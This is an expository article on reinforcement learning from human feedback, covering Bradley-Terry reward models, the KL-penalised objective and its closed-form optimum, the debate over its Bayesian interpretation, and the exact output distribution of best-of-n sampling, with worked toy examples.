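# Reinforcement learning from human preferences, reward models and best-of-n selection

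## Preference data, the reward model and two ways to use it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these judgements to assign a single score to any response, given its prompt. Training then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The method suits goals that are hard to write down as a rule but easy to recognise in an answer, such as a good summary or a helpful tone.

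The reward model can also be used without further training of the language model. In best-of-n, one draws n responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning start from the same language model and aim to raise the same score, but they generally result in different probabilities over responses.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) places RLHF within "post-training", the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions in a usable format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF covers the qualities that no program can check, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and hard-to-quantify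 preferences.

### Origins

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early paper on learning a reward from preferences, Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare video clips rather than text. Each pair of clips, one to two seconds long, showed an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and a person chose the better one. Three processes ran in parallel: the agent acted and learned from the current estimate of the reward, the system picked pairs of clips and sent them to a person, and the system refitted the reward network to all the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip, which have no obvious reward formula.

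Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their annotators picked the best of four continuations, and the training included a penalty for drifting from the starting model. 5,000 comparisons were enough to train the model to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. With 60,000 labels, the models became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Annotators liked the results, possibly because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

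A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to summarisation in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with larger models, 64,832 comparisons and much closer supervision of the annotators. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Some of the advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference rates by about five percentage points. They also tried best-of-n as "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning" and included some of the selected summaries in the next round of comparisons.

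### From comparisons to scores

One item of preference data consists of a prompt x, two responses, and a record of which response a person chose. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model's response is "Jacob Zuma". Another model's response is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions change and advice to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response. The data do not record whether the name or the advice decided the choice, or by how much.

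Scores out of ten would carry more information than comparisons if people could give them consistently. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people had trouble making fine numerical distinctions, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. Comparing two answers is also often easier than writing an ideal one. But people disagree about comparisons too. In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A model of such data therefore has to predict the probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other.

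The usual model dates from 1952, when Bradley and Terry published a method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Applied to responses a and b to a prompt x, with r for the reward, it reads

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

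Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Every response has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two values and picks the response with the larger sum. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution; a normal distribution leads instead to a model that Thurstone proposed in 1927. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model, under particular distributional assumptions. These derivations are not evidence that annotators' errors meet the assumptions, and there are reasons to think that the fit is imperfect. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random,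 because people still make mistakes when one option is far better. A single score also cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

To train the reward model, one minimises the average of the following loss over the dataset, with y_w for the response that the annotator chose and y_l for the other:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Suppose that the model currently gives response a a reward of 2 and response b a reward of 1. It then predicts that people choose a with probability 0.731. If the annotator did choose a, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.31, and a training step widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose b, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.31, and the step narrows the gap with almost three times the force. When three annotators in four choose a, the two pressures balance at σ(gap) = 0.75, a gap of log 3, or about 1.10. So a gap in reward measures how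 reliably people pick one response over the other. (If everybody picks a, no finite gap minimises the loss, and only the limits of the network or some deliberate restraint in training stop it from growing.)

In practice the reward model is a language model with the layer that predicts the next word replaced by one that outputs a single number. It relies on its earlier language training because the comparisons are sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard, which had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, enough to estimate each model's score directly. Reward data typically contain N responses and N/2 comparisons, so each response appears only once, and the network has to infer a response's score from its similarity to others. More data and larger networks improve accuracy, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1 percentage points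 for each doubling of the data and 1.8 for each doubling of the model's size.

### What comparisons can identify

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of its predictions. Since annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant can differ from one prompt to the next. The data therefore don't show that a poem with a reward of 5 is better than an answer to a tax question with a reward of 3. Sun and colleagues argue for also comparing responses to different prompts, because the gaps between such responses are larger on average and annotators make fewer mistakes. These comparisons would also fix the constants relative to one another. Developers usually pick a convention instead. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged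 zero, which sets the overall level but not the constants for individual prompts.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for whether ambiguity in the reward function matters. Some ambiguity remains even with infinite data, but it is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended application. The undetermined constant for each prompt passes this test for both uses of a reward model. Best-of-n only ranks responses to the same prompt, and in reinforcement learning the constant adds the same amount to every policy's average reward.

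The spacing of the rewards depends on the assumed curve as much as on the data. If people choose a over b 75% of the time and c over d 95% of the time, the two reward gaps are 1.10 and 2.94 under Bradley-Terry, a ratio of 2.7. Under Thurstone's model with a standard normal distribution, they are 0.67 and 1.64, a ratio of 2.4. Because the ratios differ, rescaling the rewards cannot turn one pair of gaps into the other. If we assume only that the better response wins more often than it loses, the comparisons determine only the order of the rewards, and any transformation that preserves this order fits equally well.

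Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to find good ones. They call this requirement "order consistency" and show that an ordinary classifier, trained to predict whether a response wins its comparison, can replace the Bradley-Terry model. Their argument holds for best-of-n, because any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same response on top. It holds for reinforcement learning only if reward is the only objective. Standard practice also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, so the size of the gaps between scores matters. If the top score rises from 3 to 30 and the others stay fixed, best-of-n still returns the same response, but reinforcement learning pushes the model much more strongly towards it.

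### Policies and the distance between them

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each with a probability that depends on the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and here the policy is this distribution. The reference model, π_ref, is the policy before any preference optimisation. It has usually already had instruction fine-tuning.

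Real prompts have more possible responses than anyone could list, so a toy case with four will serve for the calculations from here on.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | Reward r |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 |

The reference model produces the worst response, A, most often and the best one, D, least often. Its average reward is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose D over A 95% of the time and D over C 73% of the time.

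Any method that raises the average reward has to move probability towards C and D. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. An exact copy of the reference model has a divergence of zero. A policy that gives each of the four responses a probability of one quarter has an average reward of 1.5 and a divergence of 0.12 nats. Always returning D earns the highest possible reward, 3, with a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. Always returning A, the reference model's most likely response, gives a divergence of only log(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats. The divergence is asymmetric. It stays finite if the policy stops using one of the reference model's responses, but it is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces.

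Many compromises between reward and distance are possible between the reference model, which has reward 1 at distance zero, and the policy that always returns D. The number of samples n determines which compromise best-of-n reaches, and the penalty weight β determines which one reinforcement learning reaches.

### Selecting a response, or training the model

Best-of-n takes three steps for each prompt:

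1. Draw n responses independently from π_ref.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the others.

With n = 2 in the toy case, a draw of A and C returns C, and a draw of A and A returns A. The language model's weights never change, but the user sees better responses more often than the reference model alone would give, so the procedure amounts to a new policy. Stiennon and colleagues describe it as "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training".

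Best-of-n requires n generations and n scorings for every answer, for as long as the system runs. Stiennon and colleagues mostly used values of n from 8 to 512, went up to 2,048 in one experiment, and called the technique inefficient. However, it lets the operator change n from one request to the next or quickly replace the reward model. Best-of-n is still very unlikely to find responses that the reference model rarely writes. If the model writes a brilliant answer once in a million attempts, 64 attempts will almost never include one.

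Reinforcement learning spends its computation beforehand. It starts with the policy π as a copy of π_ref and runs a loop:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and let the current policy π write a response to each.
2. Score each response with the reward model, and subtract the penalty β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).
3. Adjust the weights of π so that responses with a high net score become more probable and those with a low one less probable.
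4. Repeat with the adjusted policy.

If D has risen from a probability of 0.1 to 0.2 during training, and β is 0.5, its net score is 3 − 0.5 × log 2 = 2.65. The net score falls further as the response's probability rises. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence, and the trade-off between this average and the reward determines where training should end. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to preserve variety and partly to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their story task, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent, because annotators judged only style.

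Both early language papers used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for the third step. An additional network, the value function, estimates the expected score of a response. Responses that score above the estimate become more likely, and the others less likely. PPO limits how far a single update can shift the policy, so training takes many small updates. Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million responses in a training run.

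Such a run takes a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for their 6.7-billion-parameter model, with a policy, a value function and a reward model all of that size. Afterwards, each answer takes a single generation and doesn't require the reward model. Which method uses less compute in total therefore depends on the number of answers. If we assume for illustration that generating and scoring a sample takes one GPU-second, best-of-64 uses 63 GPU-seconds more per answer than the trained model. After roughly 440,000 answers, that extra compute equals the 320 GPU-days of training, so the trained model uses less in total beyond that point, provided that the two methods give answers of similar quality.

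Training keeps a frozen copy of π_ref because the penalty depends on it. The reward model usually stays fixed too, although Ziegler and colleagues also tested a version that kept collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses and refitting the reward model to them. Changing the reward model or β requires another run. The trained policy is an ordinary language model, so an operator can also draw n samples from it and return the best.

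## The objective that RLHF optimises

### Reward without a penalty

The training loop subtracts a penalty from each response's score before it updates the policy. To see what the penalty does, suppose first that β is zero. With the prompt fixed, and with π(y) and r(y) as short forms of π(y | x) and r(x, y), training then maximises the policy's average reward:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y).

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so in the toy case the only optimal policy always returns D, whose reward is 3. The optimal policy would still always return D if D's reward were 2.01, just above C's. The reference model's probabilities do not appear in the formula, so they do not affect the optimum.

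Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome "distribution collapse". Neither better exploration nor a more accurate reward model would prevent it, because even an accurate reward has a maximum, and a perfect search would end at that single response. They cite losses of fluency and variety in models trained for translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code.

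If several responses tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal. Khalifa and colleagues trained a language model with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Countless texts earn the full reward, and repeating "Paris" does not increase it, but the trained model still lost most of its variety and mentioned Paris as often as possible.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

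RLHF normally maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

J_β(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best policy has an exact formula, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. Write the divergence as a sum and collect the terms:

J_β(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Take out a factor of −β:

J_β(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) · [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ].

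Because r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms in the bracket merge into one logarithm:

J_β(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ).

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing by its total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

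The denominator equals Z · π*(y). The factor Z comes out of the logarithm, and since the probabilities π(y) add up to 1, what remains is

J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, so only the last term varies with π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore has exactly one maximum, at π = π*, where its value is β log Z. π* is the tilted distribution, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β).

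Comparing two responses removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

With a Bradley-Terry reward model and β = 1, the last factor equals the odds that people prefer a to b. The reference model produces D a quarter as often as A, but people prefer D to A by odds of about 20 to 1, so π* produces D about five times as often as A. At β = 0.5, the factor is the square of those odds. Under the formula, π* never produces a response to which π_ref gives zero probability.

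### The toy case for different values of β

At β = 1, Z is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × e + 0.2 × e² + 0.1 × e³ = 4.70. Dividing each term by this total gives the four probabilities in the β = 1 row below.

| β | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (reference model) | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.360 | 0.298 | 0.220 | 0.122 | 1.103 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.288 | 0.238 | 1.551 | 0.141 |
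| 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.084 | 0.536 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.203 | 0.749 | 2.693 | 1.399 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.987 | 2.986 | 2.221 |
| 0 (limit) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.000 | 2.303 |

The optimum at β = 1 has a reward of 2.084 and a divergence of 0.536, so the objective is 1.548, which equals log 4.70. The untrained reference model gets 1 on the same objective. A model that always returns D gets 3 − 2.303 = 0.697, which is worse than the reference model.

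As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and the policy returns to π_ref. As β shrinks towards zero, the odds of D over C, which are 0.5 · exp(1/β), grow without limit. C gains probability at first and then loses it, because a response is more likely than under π_ref only if its reward exceeds β log Z. This threshold rises from 1.55 at β = 1 to 1.99 at β = 0.5, just below C's reward of 2.

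Even a very small penalty has an effect when several responses tie for the top score. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution keeps those responses in the proportions they had under π_ref. In the Paris experiment, the limit would be the reference model's distribution over texts that mention Paris, with all their variety.

### A penalty or a limit on the distance

Another version of the objective maximises the average reward subject to a maximum divergence Δ from the reference model. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) start from this version in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* and prove that the solution is unique and is again a tilted distribution. Their proof uses a Lagrange multiplier β, which is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

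A direct argument leads to the same policy. Choose β so that π* has a divergence of exactly Δ, let π be any other policy within the limit, and write E_π[r] for the average reward under π. Because π* maximises the penalised objective,

E_π*[r] − βΔ ≥ E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_π[r] − βΔ.

Cancelling βΔ at both ends leaves E_π*[r] ≥ E_π[r]. In the toy case, a limit of 0.536 nats and a penalty of β = 1 have the same solution, and no policy within that limit can have an average reward above 2.084. Loosening the limit corresponds to lowering β until the limit reaches 2.303 nats. The optimal policy then always returns D, and loosening the limit more makes no difference.

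The match between β and Δ holds for each prompt separately. Suppose a second prompt has four responses with the same reference probabilities but with rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At β = 1, its optimal policy is the one in the β = 10 row of the table, which is only 0.005 nats from the reference model. Moving 0.536 nats on this prompt would require β = 0.1. With one β for all prompts, the policy therefore moves furthest where the rewards vary most. Using a single β corresponds to limiting the average divergence over prompts, whereas Yang and colleagues limit the divergence on every prompt.

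Yang and colleagues also show that near-optimal policies must resemble each other. If a policy stays within the KL limit and its average reward is at most ε below the best possible, its KL divergence from π* is at most ε/β. At β = 1 in the toy case, any policy within 0.536 nats of π_ref that averages at least 2.074 is within about 0.01 nats of π*. Any method that meets these conditions, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning, must therefore produce almost the same distribution.

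Early practice mixed the two forms. Ziegler and colleagues set a target divergence and let a feedback controller adjust β during training. The controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, notes that this helps experiments because runs with different random seeds end at the same divergence, so their rewards are comparable. The original 2017 description of PPO already included a cruder controller that doubled or halved β to keep the divergence near a target. Most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β, and many recipes for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards have no KL term.

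### The reference model as a prior

The last line of the derivation, J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), means that maximising the objective is the same as minimising the divergence from π*. For example, at β = 1, the policy that gives each toy response a probability of one quarter has an objective of 1.378, which is 0.170 below the maximum, and its divergence from π* is 0.170 nats. The penalty uses a different divergence, the one from π_ref.

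Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the products to add up to 1. The prior is π_ref, the likelihood is exp(r/β) and the posterior is π*. The evidence is the imagined event that a response is "optimal", and the reward determines its probability for each response.

Subtracting 3 from every toy reward leaves π* unchanged and turns the likelihoods into probabilities. At β = 1, they are 1 for D, 0.37 for C, 0.14 for B and 0.05 for A. One could then sample from π* by drawing responses from the reference model, keeping each with probability equal to its likelihood, and discarding the rest. About 23% of the draws would be kept, and these would follow π* exactly.

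Sometimes the evidence has a literal meaning. If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text y is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With an ordinary preference reward, the "optimal" event is only a way to turn scores into weights.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Sampling from π* one token at a time also requires sums over many responses. The probability π* gives the next token is π_ref's probability multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over all continuations that begin with that token, then divided by the average over all continuations from the current point. Variational inference is the standard way to avoid such sums. It searches a family of manageable distributions, here the ones the network can express, for the one with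 the smallest divergence from the posterior. Statisticians call J_β(π)/β an evidence lower bound because it never exceeds log Z.

Korbak and colleagues see the main practical benefit of this as separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. If a chatbot must never swear, the target can give zero probability to every text with a curse word and keep the reference model's relative probabilities for all other texts. A developer can then approximate the target by training a model, or by discarding samples that contain curse words and drawing again. A bad result can come from a target that misrepresents what people want or from a poor approximation of a good target, and these faults need different remedies.

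### The dispute over the Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is a principled part of the objective because it turns reward maximisation into a Bayesian update. They also argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for aligning language models. One can always write the objective as expected reward by treating r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) as the reward. But this reward depends on the policy, and in their view the reinforcement learning description gives no reason for choosing it.

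The paper supports this claim by comparing methods. Maximising reward without a divergence term leads to collapse, while some methods outside reinforcement learning that minimise a divergence work well. One of them, generative distributional control, minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π* ‖ π), and performs comparably to KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised training also minimises a divergence between the distribution of its training data and the model's distribution.

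The comparison is good evidence that matching a distribution is useful, but weaker evidence against reinforcement learning, because the target distribution in RLHF is itself built from a reward. The reinforcement learning and Bayesian descriptions have the same optimum for every r and β, so the algebra gives no reason to prefer either. The Bayesian description also doesn't determine how strong the evidence should be, so β remains a free choice. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it gives limited guidance on such settings.

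They also note that the Bayesian account does not explain a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training. Part of this pattern follows from the tilted distribution. If s² is the variance of the reward under π_ref, then for large β the gain in reward is close to s²/β and the divergence is close to s²/(2β²), so the gain is about s · √(2 · KL). In the toy case s is 1, and at β = 1 the approximation gives a gain of 1.04 against a true gain of 1.08. However, this describes the optimal policy at each β, and Bai and colleagues measured policies that were still in training.

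Korbak and his co-authors presented the argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from preferences, agreed there that separating the target from its approximation was valuable, but he disagreed about the target. He argued that in practice one should often aim for a policy with no randomness, because the model should give the output that looks best given the information it has. Variety helps if someone samples the model several times and combines the results, but then the reward should reflect this, for example by rewarding a solution on the assumption that all earlier attempts have failed. A near-copy of a failed attempt would then score badly, so training would favour varied answers. Christiano considered closeness to web text a shortcut that people might use until they could specify what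 they actually wanted.

Korbak and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They grant that in translation or summarisation one may care only about the single best output, but they still see uses for the full distribution. It shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that draw on many samples often improve on the model's most likely output.

Another participant replied to Christiano that closeness to the original model matters if good feedback on difficult tasks, such as telling the truth, never becomes available. The penalty then limits how far a policy can exploit flawed feedback. It also suits developers who want a text predictor rather than an agent, since the penalised policy is a conditioned version of the original predictor. Korbak similarly suggested in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a collection of his forum comments, that web text may already roughly match human preferences,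 which would make it easier for a reward model to adjust that text than to define good behaviour from scratch.

The disagreement is mostly about how good the reward can become. If it were accurate for every response a policy might write, and gave credit for variety where variety is useful, a KL penalty in the final objective would only reduce the reward achieved. If it is accurate only for text like the reference model's, π_ref contains information that the reward lacks, and ignoring that information is a mistake. Current reward models are much closer to the second case. Christiano also wanted to limit KL divergence, but so that the policy would keep exploring during training and change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up.

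The discussion also covered systems that act over many steps, such as by querying a search engine and reading the results. Choosing good actions there seems more important than reproducing a distribution over texts. Korbak accepted that for a decision-maker, closeness to the original distribution may have only instrumental value. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, a paper from the 2020 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that a popular way of treating reinforcement learning as inference can do badly even on very basic problems, because an agent must weigh what it can learn from an action against the immediate reward. A small modification repairs the method. This weakness matters more for multi-step systems than for a single answer that a reward model scores immediately.

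### What a training run reaches

In the same discussion, Jacob Hilton wrote that a developer who tunes PPO well can drop the KL term entirely, because the algorithm's own limit on each update controls how fast the policy changes. Korbak replied that early stopping and PPO's limits are implicit KL penalties and still amount to updating a prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on using language models as predictors, expresses doubt that the exact Bayesian result holds for such implicit penalties, but in any case it treats results about the limit of training as only suggestive of what happens in practice.

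The result holds in an idealised form. PPO's limit compares the new policy with the previous policy, not with π_ref. If every step exactly maximises the average reward minus β′ times the divergence from the previous policy, each step multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/β′) and rescales them. After k steps starting from π_ref, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β′), which is the tilted distribution for β = β′/k.

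In the toy case, ten steps at β′ = 10 produce the β = 1 row of the table, so a developer who stops there has the RLHF optimum without any explicit penalty for leaving π_ref. Another 40 steps produce the β = 0.2 row, where D has a probability of 98.7%, and further steps lead towards complete collapse. The stopping time therefore determines how far the policy moves from π_ref, as β does when there is an explicit penalty. With that penalty, the policy stays at π* however long an ideal run continues.

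*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* attributes collapse to the update rule. It proposes an alternative that reinforces each response by a finite amount, so that the response's final logit (unnormalised log-probability) is its initial logit plus its reward. Exponentiating and normalising these logits gives π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) / Z, the tilted distribution at β = 1. Korbak instead argues that "the optimal policy itself is the problem". The two diagnoses are compatible because changing either the objective or the update rule can lead to the same distribution.

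Real updates are not exact, and a finite run with an explicit penalty can also end far from π*. The network has to fit all prompts with one set of weights, and it learns only from the responses it happens to sample. Suppose the reference model writes a certain response once in a million attempts, and people prefer it to any ordinary response two times in three, a reward gap of 0.7. At β = 0.05, π* multiplies the response's odds by exp(14), or about 1.2 million, and gives it a probability of 55%. Even two million samples, spread over thousands of prompts, would probably not include this response to this prompt. Training could reach it only if rewarding similar responses made it more common.

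A property of the optimum allows a partial check. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

r(y) − β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = β log Z,

so at the optimum every response to a prompt has the same net score. In the toy case at β = 1, that score is 1.548. Under the policy that gives each response a probability of one quarter, the net scores run from 0.47 for A to 2.08 for D, and training would continue to move probability towards D. But equal net scores do not prove that a run has reached π*. A policy that produces only C and D, in the ratio 0.314 to 0.427, gives both a net score of 1.249. Its own samples would look perfectly balanced, although A and B are missing and the objective is 0.299 below its maximum.

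## The distribution that best-of-n produces

Best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the best one, which determines the probability of every response exactly. Because it involves no training, there is no gap between a target distribution and the one a training run reaches.

### The probability of each response

In the toy case with n = 4, best-of-n returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.4⁴ = 0.0256. It returns either A or B if no draw is C or D, which has probability 0.7⁴ = 0.2401, so B alone has probability 0.2401 − 0.0256 = 0.2145. Similarly, C has probability 0.9⁴ − 0.7⁴ = 0.4160, and D has the remaining 0.3439.

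The general formula needs only the rank score Q_x(y), the share of the reference model's responses to prompt x that score no higher than y. Write Q_x⁻(y) for the share that score strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability Q_x(y)^n, and all of them score lower with probability Q_x⁻(y)^n. The best draw is y when the first of these happens without the second:

π^(n)(y) = Q_x(y)^n − Q_x⁻(y)^n.

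*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the case where no two responses have the same reward. If several responses tie, the formula gives their combined probability, and choosing at random among the tied draws divides that probability among them in proportion to their probabilities under π_ref.

| n | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
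|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference model) | 0.4000 | 0.3000 | 0.2000 | 0.1000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.1600 | 0.3300 | 0.3200 | 0.1900 | 1.540 |
| 4 | 0.0256 | 0.2145 | 0.4160 | 0.3439 | 2.078 |
| 8 | 0.0007 | 0.0570 | 0.3728 | 0.5695 | 2.511 |
| 16 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.1820 | 0.8147 | 2.811 |
| 64 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0012 | 0.9988 | 2.999 |

Four samples are enough to make the worst response rare, but it takes seven before the best one wins more than half the time.

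On most real prompts, each response has a tiny probability, and the formula simplifies. Factoring the difference of powers gives

π^(n)(y) = π_ref(y) · [ Q_x(y)^(n−1) + Q_x(y)^(n−2) · Q_x⁻(y) + … + Q_x⁻(y)^(n−1) ].

The bracket has n terms. If π_ref(y) is very small, Q_x⁻(y) is almost equal to Q_x(y), so every term is close to Q_x(y)^(n−1), and

π^(n)(y) ≈ n · Q_x(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y).

The simpler version can also be read term by term. Any of the n draws can be the winner, that draw is y with probability π_ref(y), and the other n − 1 draws must all score no higher. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) treats the responses as a continuum, for which this formula is exact. In the toy case at n = 4, it gives 0.102, 0.412, 0.583 and 0.400, which add up to 1.50 instead of 1, because it counts a set of draws twice if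 the winning response appears in it twice.

Best-of-n makes a response more likely when the factor n · Q_x(y)^(n−1) exceeds 1. At n = 4, this happens for responses above roughly the 63rd percentile of the reference model's output, and all others become less likely. At n = 64, only the top 6.4% become more likely.

### Rare responses and the order of the scores

Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under π_ref. Each of the n terms in the bracket above is at most 1, so their sum is at most n. More simply, best-of-n can return only a response it has drawn, and the chance that n draws include y is at most n · π_ref(y). In the toy case with n = 4, D becomes 3.44 times as likely.

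This limit holds for any reward model, including a faulty one. If the reference model writes a particular response once in a million attempts, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, even if the reward model gives it the highest score. The tilted distribution has no such limit at a fixed β, since a large enough reward can outweigh any small probability. The limit also applies to a class of responses, but it gives little protection against common faults. If 10% of the reference model's answers contain a certain error and the reward model scores all of those answers above the rest, best-of-16 returns one of them 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81% of the time.

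The formula depends on the reward only through Q_x, so only the order of the scores matters. Best-of-n therefore treats prompts with large and small reward differences alike. If a prompt has the same reference probabilities as the toy case but reward gaps a tenth as large, the RLHF optimum at β = 1 barely moves from the reference model, while best-of-4 gives the same four probabilities as in the toy case. Whether this is an advantage depends on what the small differences mean. If the responses really are about equally good, best-of-n moves away from the reference model for almost no benefit.

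### The win rate

Average reward depends on how far apart the scores are, and a measure that ignores those gaps suits best-of-n better. For this reason, Gui and colleagues use the win rate, which is how often a response drawn from the policy has a higher reward than one drawn from the reference model.

For best-of-n the answer needs almost no calculation. Take n + 1 independent draws from π_ref, give n of them to best-of-n and keep the last as the opponent. Without ties, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n wins with probability

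n / (n + 1).

Under the reward model used for selection, a best-of-2 response beats a single independent sample from the same model two-thirds of the time, a best-of-4 response 80% of the time, and a best-of-64 response 98.5% of the time. These rates are the same for every prompt and every reward model that assigns no ties.

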